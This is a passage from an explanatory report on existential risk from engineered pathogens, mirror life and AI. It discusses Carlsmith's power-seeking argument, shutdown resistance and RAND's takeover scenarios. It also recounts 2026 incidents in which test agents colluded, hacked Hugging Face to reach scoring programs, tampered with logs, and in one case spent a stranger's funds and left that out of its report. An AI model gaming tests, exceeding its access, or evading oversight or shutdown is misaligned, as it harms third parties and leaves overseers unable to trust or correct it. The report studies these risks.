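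People would also change their behaviour, presumably more drastically than during Covid if the disease killed most of those who caught it. *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (Thorstad, 2023) cites an estimate that distancing and similar measures had cut cases 67-fold in Wuhan and the surrounding province by the end of February 2020. But if a disease spread widely before anyone fell ill, people would start isolating too late, and some would have to keep working in any case to supply food and water.

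Medicine might help less against a designed pathogen than against a natural one. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that bringing every country's health system up to international standards would cut deaths from ordinary biological attacks by 20%, but the risk of extinction by only 1%. They reason that anyone who wanted to kill everybody would design a pathogen to evade the available drugs and vaccines. They chose the 1% figure to be cautious, and it isn't based on data. Snyder-Beattie has since emphasised physical barriers, which don't have to be matched to a particular organism. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he said protective equipment against respiratory infection could cost about 50 cents per person per year if the price fell to $10 and each item lasted 20 years.

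### Weapons that nobody can aim

A government has little reason to build a weapon that would kill its own citizens. Many of the tournament's forecasters argued that biological weapons have limited strategic value because they are expensive to develop, are harder to direct at an enemy than bullets or nuclear warheads, and have no record of winning wars. The forecasters also named some exceptions, such as a state without nuclear weapons that might want a cheaper deterrent, or a group that wanted to kill everyone and wouldn't care that its weapon was indiscriminate.

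Millett and Snyder-Beattie take the deterrence argument seriously, though they know of no state programme that tried to make a weapon capable of causing extinction. Thorstad replies that states already have a more precise deterrent in nuclear weapons, and that a claim this serious needs much more support than a sentence or two. A deterrent also works only if the enemy knows about it, and the Soviet biological programme, the largest of all, was secret. But even a secret stockpile can leak or fall into the hands of people with other plans.

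Millett and Snyder-Beattie use the historical record to make a rough estimate of how often states use biological weapons. They list offensive programmes in eleven countries during the twentieth century, and 18 uses or suspected uses by states between 1915 and 2000. This implies about a 20% chance of use per year, which they halve because so many of the cases occurred during the world wars. One set of Japanese attacks on Chinese towns averaged 330 casualties, but one attack started a regional outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people.

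Ord stresses the size of the Soviet programme, which had 9,000 scientists and stockpiled tons of pathogens. Thorstad instead quotes a weapons expert who concluded that in twenty years the programme produced nothing that would have changed the outcome of a battle. Both could be right, because scientists who can alter an organism in a laboratory are still far from having a weapon that a general would choose to use.

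Private attackers have achieved much less. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite 24 biological crimes between 1990 and 2015, which caused one death, and 42 bioterrorist incidents between 1972 and 2014. The only deadly incident among those 42 was the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people. Olvera, in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, interviewed people with decades of laboratory experience about why attacks are so rare, and found that biological weapons are difficult to make.

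A few groups have wanted mass death. Millett and Snyder-Beattie name two that wrote or plotted in defence of nature, the Gaia Liberation Front and R.I.S.E., and say that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sought biological weapons to cause extinction. Thorstad says the claim about Aum is false. The cult had money and trained scientists but failed to make a working anthrax weapon, and its successful attacks used chemicals.

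Most of the tournament's teams calculated a base rate for attacks by counting only those that had succeeded on the scale in question, so they started from zero. For natural pandemics, the teams started from the historical record. Their most common estimate was a 0.3% to 0.35% annual chance of a disease that kills more than 1% of humanity within five years, which they then adjusted for modern conditions.

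The absence of any catastrophic attack between 1915 and 2000 barely rules out an annual risk of 3.5%, which is far above any serious estimate. Even at that risk, there would be about a 5% chance of going 85 years without such an attack. The record is much better evidence that most attackers fail than that extreme attacks are very unlikely.

### Three attempts at a probability

Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the risk of extinction in three ways and called the results rough guesses. For the first, they used the 2008 Oxford survey's estimate of 2% by 2100.

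For the second, they began with a risk assessment that the American government had commissioned on experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. It put the annual chance that an accident in the United States would cause a pandemic at between 0.002% and 0.1%. They doubled this to include deliberate misuse, then quadrupled it, assuming that a quarter of such research is American, to get a worldwide chance of 0.016% to 0.8% a year. Finally, they assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would lead to an existential catastrophe.

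The third method uses a power law found in statistics on violence, in which each tenfold increase in deaths makes an event rarer by the same factor. For chemical and biological terrorism, that factor is about three. Extending the pattern to five billion deaths gives each attack about a 1 in 70,000 chance of killing that many people. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed one attack a year and a one in ten chance that so many deaths would lead to extinction. Their similar calculation for war assumed that a new war starts every two years and that biological weapons are responsible for a tenth of the very worst wars.

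| Method | Risk per year | Risk over a century |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 survey, engineered pandemics | Not given | About 2% (by 2100) |
| Laboratory accidents and misuse | 0.0000016% to 0.00008% | 0.00016% to 0.008% |
| Power law, terrorism | 0.00014% | 0.014% |
| Power law, war | 0.00005% | 0.005% |

The highest of these estimates is more than 10,000 times the lowest. Apart from the survey, all are far below Ord's 1 in 30. The superforecasters' 0.01% falls inside the range of the calculations, but the agreement means little, because each calculation depends on a number that somebody chose. In the second method, that number is 1 in 10,000, which Millett and Snyder-Beattie call "somewhat arbitrary". If the right number were 1 in 100, the estimate would be a hundred times higher.

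A more specific problem with the terrorism estimate is that its formula treats every attack as killing at least one person, while its frequency of one attack a year comes from records in which almost no attack killed anyone. If only one attack in 42 is deadly, the estimate should be about forty times lower. The deeper problem is that the estimate extends the same straight line from attacks with a handful of victims to five billion deaths, and the causes of small attacks may not scale up that way. Most attackers lack the skill to make any contagious weapon, and a disease that kills billions must overcome obstacles that a poisoned letter doesn't face.

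Thorstad argues that Millett and Snyder-Beattie offer little credible support even for their lower numbers. He also criticises Ord's estimate of 1 in 30, because he finds mostly familiar facts in Ord's chapter about laboratory leaks, old weapons programmes and cheaper biotechnology. This criticism is fair, since none of these facts explains how a terrible pandemic would lead to extinction. He adds that the American risk assessment, which is about a thousand pages long, modelled no outcome worse than 80 million deaths. His claim that the expert consensus is disbelief in high estimates has weaker support. He cites several papers and an expert panel, but no survey of the field exists.

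Millett and Snyder-Beattie's best reply is that their calculations are based on the past. We can't use history to predict what will happen if advanced biotechnology becomes cheap and easy to use, so the true risk could be much higher than they estimated. A reader of Thorstad's post similarly argued that amateur biology may be far more dangerous in 2085 than in 2023, and that there could be no empirical evidence of that yet.

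They also argue that uncertainty about a tiny risk should usually make us more worried. Someone who is 90% confident that the risk is one in a million and 10% confident in Ord's figure should put the overall risk at about 1 in 300, because Ord's figure dominates the average. The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends almost entirely on how much credence Ord's figure deserves, which is what he and Thorstad disagree about.

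Millett and Snyder-Beattie wanted these numbers so they could compare the cost-effectiveness of reducing the risk with that of ordinary healthcare. Like Bostrom, they counted the lives of future generations, which makes even a tiny reduction in the risk look valuable. When they discounted the distant future, ordinary healthcare looked more cost-effective under the two methods that gave lower risk estimates. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad argues that such calculations overstate the benefit, partly because they leave out the other dangers that might end humanity anyway.

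### Mirror life

Bacteria built from mirror-image molecules would avoid some of the obstacles that stop an ordinary pandemic. The main warning about them is *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), an article in *Science* by 38 researchers. Most of the researchers were initially sceptical of the danger, and some had once hoped to create such organisms.

Many of life's molecules have a handedness, like gloves, and all known organisms use the same hand for each kind. Their DNA is "right-handed" and the building blocks of their proteins are "left-handed". Existing life couldn't evolve into its mirror image, because evolution works in small steps and everything would have to reverse at once. Somebody would have to build a mirror bacterium, and Adamala and colleagues thought doing so was at least a decade away and would need large investments.

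A mirror bacterium could probably feed itself, because some nutrients have no handedness and are common enough in the environment and inside living bodies for ordinary bacteria to grow on them. It might also evade the immune system, which recognises invaders largely by the shape of their molecules. In experiments, mirror-image proteins resisted being cut up, a step that normally alerts the body's defences, and did not reliably lead to antibodies. Bacteria enter the body through the skin and gut all the time, and a healthy immune system clears them. If it couldn't clear mirror bacteria, they might multiply unchecked and kill the host, even without the special adaptations that ordinary pathogens need.

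The same mismatch could protect the bacteria outdoors. Viruses that infect ordinary bacteria couldn't infect them, and many microscopic predators and natural antibiotics might be ineffective against them. Adamala and colleagues therefore could not rule out an invasion of many ecosystems, with lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Doctors might protect some patients with mirror-image antibiotics, but nobody could treat whole ecosystems. Building in a weakness, such as dependence on a nutrient found only in laboratories, would not be a secure safeguard, because the bacteria might evolve out of it or another researcher might remove it.

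If all this is right, mirror bacteria would resemble the frog fungus more than influenza. The final-size equation would no longer apply, because people would catch the infection from soil, water and animals as well as from one another, and the danger would not fall as the population shrank. An isolated village would be safe only until the bacteria reached its land, and its crops and livestock could die too. This makes mirror life one of the few biological scenarios in which extinction doesn't depend on the infection spreading from person to person until it reaches everyone.

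Roberts, in *Mirror Microbes*, reports that experts see an existential threat to life on Earth. Adamala and colleagues are more careful and write of unprecedented and irreversible harm, but don't predict human extinction. No mirror cell exists to test, so the evidence comes from individual molecules and general principles. David Relman, one of the 38 scientists, said in CISAC's *Health Policy Forum* that the group had looked for a fatal flaw in its reasoning and found none. That is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show how likely the danger is.

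*Moderately skeptical of risks of mirror biology*, a forum post from the week after the warning, puts the chance that mirror bacteria would be a serious threat at about 10%. Its author, who says he is not a biologist, had previously put it at almost zero. He argues that several independent uncertainties would all have to turn out badly, and that newly identified dangers usually look smaller on closer study. Some existing antibiotics have no handedness, or are mixtures of both mirror forms, and might work on mirror bacteria unchanged. But he concedes that wild animals would need protecting as well as people. One of his examples of an exaggerated scare is the ozone hole, but the hole was real and governments dealt with it by banning the chemicals responsible, so the example supports the warning at least as well as it supports his skepticism. He agrees that the research isn't worth the risk.

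British science advisers noted that reversed molecules might help a bacterium hide from the immune system but might also make it harder for the bacterium to infect ordinary cells, according to KZ24 News' *Опасность зеркальной жизни* (2026). The same article reports that the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned this year of potentially catastrophic spread in some scenarios. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026) treats the harm as irreversible and aims to stop anyone from making the first organism. The "decade away" estimate is almost two years old, and The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that advances in synthetic biology and AI are bringing the technology closer.

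### Gene drives

A gene drive is a piece of genetic material that parents pass on to more than half of their offspring, whereas a gene that one parent carries usually passes to only half. A drive can spread through a wild population even if it harms the animals that carry it. Researchers hope to use drives against mosquitoes that transmit malaria, either by making them unable to carry the parasite or by reducing their numbers.

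A gene drive, which is a gene that spreads by itself and can wipe out a population, would spread slowly among humans because it moves only from parent to child. Suppose a perfect drive began in one person and reached all of their descendants. If each couple had two children, the number of carriers would at most double every generation, so reaching 8.2 billion people would take 33 generations, or more than 800 years. Somebody would surely notice, and an ordinary genetic test could identify carriers.

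A gene drive in another species, such as an insect that can breed many times a year, could do serious damage much sooner. It might spread beyond the country that approved it, or remove a species on which others depend. This could cause ecological disaster and hunger in some regions. It is hard to see how it would lead to human extinction, because people eat many crops, and the main cereals don't need insects to pollinate them.

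Ord mentions gene drives in *The Precipice* as a sign of how quickly biotechnology is advancing, but his 1 in 30 estimate is for engineered pandemics. Kevin Esvelt, who helped develop the idea of building drives with modern gene-editing tools and co-wrote the mirror-life warning with 37 others, has argued that drives favour the defender because they spread slowly, sequencing reveals them, and a second drive can overwrite the first.

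### Heritable changes to humans

Heritable editing means altering an embryo, egg or sperm so that the change passes to later generations. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first births from edited embryos in 2018, and a court later sent him to prison.

A few writers have treated this as a threat to the species. In *Protecting the Endangered Human* (2002), the lawyers George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi called for a treaty against it. They argued that an altered branch of humanity might see ordinary people as inferior, and that one group might try to destroy the other. Joy also worried that people might re-engineer themselves into separate and unequal species, though he presented this mainly as a threat to equality. In both arguments, people would do the killing or oppressing and use genetic differences as the excuse, and people have often killed and oppressed each other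 without genetic engineering.

A popular edit could also carry a hidden flaw, or make people too alike to resist some future disease. Biologists widely associate low genetic diversity with vulnerability to infection, although McCallum and colleagues describe how Tasmanian devils, which have very little diversity, still evolved some resistance to their cancer. For a flaw to endanger humanity, almost everyone would have to inherit it. About 130 million babies are born each year, nearly all conceived without a laboratory, so even an edit that a million couples chose every year would take generations to reach most people. Doctors would probably see the harm in the first children long before then, and parents could stop choosing the edit.

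Under Bostrom's broader definition, heritable editing could still be an existential threat without killing anyone, for instance if a lasting dictatorship used it to make its subjects obedient. The dictatorship would need to control reproduction almost everywhere for several generations, and a government with that much power would have taken away most of humanity's prospects before the first edited children grew up.

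## How could AI end humanity?

An engineered pathogen can't notice that people have gone into isolation and find another way to reach them. A sufficiently capable AI system might, which is one reason some researchers think AI could kill everyone even if disease couldn't. Their main argument concerns loss of control, so nobody in it has to intend any harm. It has five premises:

1. Companies or governments will build very capable AI systems that pursue goals.
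2. The aims of some of these systems will differ from the ones their developers intended.
3. Most aims give a system reasons to gain resources and resist correction.
4. Such systems could overpower human opposition.
5. The result could be permanent.

An AI can have a "goal" in this sense without feelings or consciousness. A chess program has one because it chooses moves by working out which are likely to win. The argument fails if any one premise is false, but the premises don't have to be certain to justify concern, since even a 5% chance of losing humanity's future would be alarming.

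### Carlsmith's calculation

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) multiplies six probabilities to estimate how likely certain AI systems are to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Thorstad thought the estimate far too high. These systems would outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy and persuasion. They would also make and carry out plans, and their picture of the world would be accurate enough to show what they could gain from power over people.

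| Premise | Probability, if the premises above it are true | Probability of everything so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than systems that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
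| Some systems in use do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith called his 5% "highly-unstable", and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. Adding only ten percentage points to the probability of each of the first five premises raises the original 5% to 12%. Thorstad's estimate of 1 in 5 million corresponds to a probability of about 8% for each of the six premises. Nate Soares, who also reviewed Carlsmith's work, put the risk above 75%, which corresponds to about 95% for each premise.

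Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that splitting a prediction into many steps almost automatically produces a low number, because people hesitate to call any single step nearly certain. They may also forget to judge each step as if the earlier ones had happened, which can make it much more likely. Carlsmith's premises cover only one route to an AI catastrophe, and other routes would add to the total risk. But the estimate could also be too high, because a detailed story can seem more likely than it is. Nobody has a record of accurate forecasts about anything in the table.

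### Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect the worst

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that human extinction is the default result of building superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost every mental task. Developers build a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well in training. They don't write its aims line by line, and nobody can yet reliably read those aims from the numbers.

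Yudkowsky and Soares compare this process with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced people who use contraception. They expect training to produce aims that fit the training but lead to very different behavior once a system has more options. Even without hating anyone, the system would use land, energy and materials for its own purposes, and people would die much as wild animals do when a city expands. Developers would also have to get the aims right before a system became strong enough to defeat humanity, because they couldn't correct a mistake afterwards.

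Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. MIRI calls extinction the "expected outcome" if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods. That claim is conditional, whereas Carlsmith's 5% allows for the possibility that nobody builds dangerous systems. Without his first two premises, his estimate would be 40% × 65% × 40% × 95%, or about 10%. Part of the remaining gap arises because MIRI assumes more capable systems than Carlsmith does. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by MIRI researchers, drops the condition and describes the default course of AI development as unacceptably likely to end in extinction.

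Yudkowsky and Soares are right that developers can't reliably give a system exactly the aims they want. But this doesn't show that the system's aims will be fatal, which Yudkowsky and Soares would need to show to justify their near-certainty.

### Will anyone build such systems?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, doubts that today's leading methods can produce human-level intelligence. He argues that language models lack a good model of the physical world, lasting memory and a real ability to plan because they learn mainly by predicting text. He expects progress to require different designs, and is himself working on AI that can plan. Even if he is right, that affects when dangerous systems might arrive more than whether they will. Recent AI agents, programs that work through long tasks with little supervision, have pursued complicated projects for days. That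 is hard to reconcile with a strong version of his claim about planning, although the projects took place entirely in software.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly and take particular care where mistakes are dangerous. On their view, a model that excels on a test won't soon run a hospital or an army. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts that equate test scores with real-world power, but it is less reassuring about AI companies, which can adopt their own products quickly.

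Developers could also try to build tools that answer questions without pursuing goals. Carlsmith replies that companies have a strong incentive to build systems that act, because they are more useful. He adds that goal-directed behaviour might emerge anyway as a by-product of making systems more sophisticated. Russell, Kahneman and colleagues (2023) observed companies shifting towards general-purpose systems that act on their own. Developers would now have to change direction deliberately to keep goal-directed AI from being the norm.

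### Would their aims go wrong?

Today's chatbots usually understand what people mean and mostly try to do it, which counts against older fears that a machine would cause disaster by following instructions too literally. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such a machine would never be given important tasks, because it would first fail at countless small ones. The comparison with evolution is also imperfect. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees had no say in how humans developed, whereas people control much of the process that produces AI and can test a system, find a fault and train it again.

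An AI system that behaves well in a test may not behave well afterwards. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests because their software detected the test and reduced pollution until it ended. Engineers did this deliberately, but training might produce something similar by accident if a system can tell when people are checking it. For this reason, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) adds to Carlsmith's argument the condition that some systems will be able to tell whether they are in training or in use.

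Testing could still work if developers learned to inspect a system's aims directly, or if they kept it from distinguishing tests from real tasks. Nobody knows whether those methods will improve faster than the systems do. Carlsmith's 40% probability that power-seeking will be hard to avoid is a guess about this, and is one of the two lowest figures in his table.

### Why a machine might resist correction

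The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving. Like staying switched on, having money, computing power and influence is useful for many different goals. Researchers call this "instrumental convergence", because systems with different final goals would converge on the same means.

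In a 2019 article, Anthony Zador and LeCun replied that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. They argued that humans have that desire because evolution rewarded it in a social species, and that machines have no such history. They may well be right that machines lack this instinct, but the coffee robot could still try to stay switched on if it worked out that doing so would help it fetch the coffee.

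A better objection is that counting "most aims" is a mistake, because developers don't choose aims at random. They can give a system a narrow task with a deadline and a small budget, and a program booking a flight would gain little from controlling a power station. Seeking power also takes effort and attracts attention. So a system could have a reason to gain power that is too weak to affect what it does.

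Carlsmith's argument can still hold despite this objection, because it requires only that some systems seek power, and companies want AI to take on longer and more open-ended work. A system that runs a business for a year has far more use for money and influence than one that books a flight. Still, the objection suggests that the danger depends on what people ask AI to do, which gives developers a practical reason to prefer limited tasks.

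### Why not switch it off?

People can switch off any AI system that runs on computers they control, provided they know something is wrong and act in time. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend familiar engineering protections, such as giving each system only the access it needs and installing automatic cut-offs. These would stop many failures, including some in which the system had bad aims.

A dangerous AI system could be hard to turn off. A system with a reason to avoid a shutdown would also have a reason to hide behaviour that might prompt one. If it had copied itself to computers elsewhere, turning off the original would achieve little. If a hospital network or an electricity company relied on AI, turning it off might kill people, so managers would hesitate. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a paper by MIRI researchers, calls on governments to build the capability to halt dangerous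 AI activities, which suggests the researchers don't think an adequate one exists.

Switching off an AI works well against a single misbehaving program in a data centre, but poorly against a capable system that people depend on. How well it works in future will depend partly on the decisions people make about access and monitoring before anything goes wrong.

### Could AI overpower everyone?

Supporters of the argument often compare our position with that of chimpanzees, whose fate depends on a more intelligent species. Carlsmith finds this suggestive but points out that chimpanzees have never controlled the fate of mice, though they are much cleverer. Intelligence gives little power without technology, cooperation and a physical means of acting.

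AI systems could have advantages over humans in speed and ease of copying. Carlsmith cites estimates that computer chips can operate about ten million times as fast as neurons fire. Anyone with the necessary hardware can also copy a program. Fast thinking wouldn't speed up everything, though. Factories would still take time to build, and experiments on living cells would still be limited by the speed of biological processes.

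Narayanan and Kapoor add that people would have AI as well. They doubt that AI alone will greatly outperform people using AI in areas such as persuasion and forecasting, where the task may limit performance more than the human brain does. Defenders would also outnumber a single rogue system, but that advantage shrinks if the defenders' AI shares the same fault, or if many systems go wrong together. In Carlsmith's version, the power that many separate systems gain could add up, so no single system would have to take over the world quickly.

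He gives a 40% chance that large-scale damage would lead to humans permanently losing power, and a 60% chance that people would respond in time. A trillion-dollar disaster would be hard to ignore, but competing companies and countries might keep using dangerous systems for fear of falling behind.

### RAND's three scenarios

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (RAND, 2025) examines whether AI could kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, who worked on the study with an engineer and a mathematician, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The researchers hypothesized that no scenario would make AI conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered, and then tried to disprove this. They considered only whether AI could cause extinction through nuclear war, disease or changes to the climate, not whether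 it would try.

Vermeer's team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. A government might let AI take part in launch decisions, AI might deceive the people who make them, or it might gain unauthorised control of the weapons. But even if it launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, the explosions couldn't reach everyone and the fallout couldn't cover all the farmland. The team also thought the resulting nuclear winter would probably leave survivors.

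Disease was a more plausible route. The difficulty, as with any pandemic, would be reaching the last survivors. AI would need human helpers or very capable robots to get to communities that had deliberately cut themselves off. RAND's researchers couldn't say whether extinction by this route was likely, but The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes them as writing that "we cannot rule out the possibility".

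The third scenario was malicious geoengineering, or deliberate damage to the climate. Vermeer's team thought people could survive faster ordinary warming by moving, as far as the poles if necessary. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. The team calculated that a few hundred million tonnes of them could make the whole Earth uninhabitable for humans. They judged this a true extinction threat but, according to The Sociable, also said it was "unclear how AI might be instrumental" in it. With or without AI, somebody would have to hide a vast manufacturing programme from the rest of the world.

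According to Vermeer's team, AI would need four things to succeed in any of these scenarios:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control over key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing;
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it.

Today's AI depends on power stations, chip factories and repair crews, so a system that killed the people who maintain it would soon stop working. This makes extinction by AI very unlikely in the next few years. It offers less protection in the longer term, because a system that could plan would have a reason to cooperate with people until robots could do the maintenance.

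Yudkowsky and Soares would reject the claim that AI must aim at extinction to cause it, since they expect people to die as a side effect. RAND's researchers argue that nobody could manufacture so much gas by accident, because it would take deliberate concealment. But AI would need to hide its work only while people could still interfere. If it had already taken control, it could make the planet uninhabitable through its industry without intending to kill anyone. RAND's study is therefore better evidence about an attack on a working civilisation than about what might follow a takeover.

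It also covers only three methods, and a superintelligence might find better ones. Yudkowsky and Soares compare humanity to a weak chess player who can't predict a grandmaster's moves but can predict the result. The comparison assumes that AI would be that much stronger than humanity in a world that, unlike chess, has no fixed rules or equal starting positions. It is also impossible to check whether an unspecified method would work. Vermeer cautiously concludes that it is "not absurd" that AI could kill everyone, and plausible that someone will build a system with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally.

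### Would it be permanent?

Carlsmith thinks an AI takeover would differ from ordinary accidents most sharply in its permanence. Radioactive contamination is hard to remove, but it isn't trying to spread or to stop anyone from cleaning it up. AI systems that had gained power in pursuit of some aim would keep trying to hold on to it.

Human tyrannies have always ended or changed, which is some reason to expect that people could recover from an AI takeover. Dictators die, their heirs quarrel, and their soldiers and officials may refuse orders. Most of these weaknesses come from depending on people. AI systems with robots to do their work wouldn't need human cooperation, and they could copy themselves with their aims intact. They might still break down or fight one another, although a war between them wouldn't necessarily leave people better off.

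Carlsmith puts a 95% probability on permanent disempowerment being an existential catastrophe. He is concerned about systems that take control against people's wishes. He doesn't assume that humans should keep power in every circumstance, and a future run by machines could conceivably go well. People could lose their future to an unwanted takeover without dying, so RAND's doubts about killing the last survivors don't settle whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe.

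### What AI agents did in 2026

Until recently, the evidence for this argument was mostly reasoning and small experiments. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* found many examples of AI systems exploiting badly specified goals, but no public example of a misaligned system seeking power.

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether AI can break into software. Each agent had instructions to use one particular flaw. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what went wrong. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to control them.

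An estimated 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible, and agents stuck on these began to look for ways to cheat. OpenAI meant every agent to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

The investigators used an AI tool to classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It classified 97 as wanting information about the program that would score their work or access to it, 89 as wanting solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 as wanting shared infrastructure or login details. Only 21 showed an interest in helping the other agents. Most had several motives. Hugging Face's investigators thought the attackers were after test materials and solutions, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI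 After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, while Wijk and colleagues thought the scoring program mattered more. In both accounts, the agents were trying to pass a test rather than hurt anyone.

The agents also wrongly assumed that the scoring program would check how they had reached their answers. OpenAI hadn't set up such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anybody.

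This is good evidence that a system's aims can differ from what its developers intended. Many agents generated reasoning that described the attack as unethical and outside their task, but continued anyway. It also supports the claim that an ordinary aim can create reasons to gain resources, because the agents collected login details and computing access for the sake of a test score.

The evidence about resisting correction is more mixed. At least a fifth of the agents in the sample showed an interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% managed it on a small scale. In the cases the investigators saw, the purpose was to fool the scoring program, not human supervisors. Some agents ran experiments likely to end their own runs, usually after concluding that they could no longer pass. Continuing to run was useful to them only while it could still earn a score. That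 fits Russell's coffee example better than any survival instinct, and it shows that a system's aims can sometimes give it a reason to accept shutdown.

Many of the agents stopped at the same time on 12 July, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish, and Hugging Face ended the attack the next day by locking out the rest. OpenAI had missed an earlier chance to stop the agents. It investigated unusual activity on 5 July, replaced the affected system and wiped the agents' old messages, but new agents were communicating again within a day of the restart.

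The incident supports only limited conclusions. OpenAI had deliberately switched off some safeguards for the test, and most of the attackers ran on a research model that it didn't intend to release. The sample contains only agents that used the message board, a small share of those OpenAI launched. The three investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which about 5% of the attackers ran on, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They also didn't investigate the question most relevant to extinction, whether the agents would have done something far more harmful in other circumstances.

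At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests. The problem therefore affected more than one company's models, although faulty test setups partly explain it. OpenAI later told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026).

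Two cases from October are more telling in one respect, because the tasks were ordinary. *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI models told to look up public data broke into live systems and took private records. Another model had no funds for a coding task, so it spent test cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet and left this out of its report. The omission is closer to hiding something from people than most of what the July investigators saw, but one omission doesn't establish that the model intended to deceive.

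California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to IBTimes UK, the state claims that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though these were not necessarily successful attacks. The complaint also describes an agent that escaped its restrictions during training on 20 September. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. No court has tested these claims. If the account is accurate, OpenAI was able to stop the agent, but its procedures failed to do so promptly.

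One of the July investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack "a major warning shot" and predicted that it might be the last. The description is reasonable, and OpenAI used the same phrase, but the October disclosures have already given people further warnings.

None of these incidents shows that AI could defeat a determined human response, let alone do so permanently. They should change some of Carlsmith's numbers much more than others. If someone now treated his first two premises as certain, raised the probability that power-seeking is hard to avoid from 40% to 60%, and left the rest unchanged, the total would rise from 5% to about 15%. Even certainty about the first four premises would give only 38%, because the estimate would still include his 40% chance that people fail to regain control.

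## Does AI make an engineered pandemic more likely?

AI already makes some of the work behind an engineered pandemic easier. It is less clear that AI makes one much more likely, because most of the help researchers have measured is with tasks done at a computer, and building a biological weapon also takes laboratory skill.

AI could make an engineered pandemic more likely in four ways. Chatbots can teach novices, and specialised biological models can help experts design new organisms. AI agents can do part of the work themselves. An AI system that people no longer control could use disease as a weapon against them.

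*Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, says that biosecurity researchers at first focused on chatbots and biological models. In the paper's terms, chatbots "raise the floor" by giving novices knowledge that only specialists used to have, while biological models "raise the ceiling" by extending what experts can do. Raising the floor mainly makes a catastrophe more likely, because more people could attempt one, while raising the ceiling could also make it more lethal.

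| Route | Who gains | Main effect | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | Novices | More people could attempt an attack | Large gains on written tasks, no significant gain in the one large laboratory trial |
| Biological design tools | Experts and states | The worst possible pathogen gets worse | AI-designed viruses that infect bacteria, but none that infect people |
| Agents that do laboratory work | Both | More attackers, and possibly worse pathogens | Good results on separate tasks, some of them with a robot |
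| AI outside human control | The AI system | An attacker that disease can't harm | No known case |

The number of possible attackers matters because people who want to kill on a vast scale rarely know how. David Manheim, who founded a research group on long-term risks, said in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that most people don't want to commit terrorism. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, fears that AI will give expert help to malicious people of average ability, and that one of them will eventually use it to kill millions. Nobody knows how many such people exist. A novice using a chatbot would most likely try to copy a known disease, which would face all the obstacles that stop ordinary pandemics from killing everyone.

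### What novices managed in a laboratory

Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much an AI system raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with other available help. A determined novice already has search engines, textbooks and videos, so the fair comparison is between somebody who uses AI and somebody who uses those.

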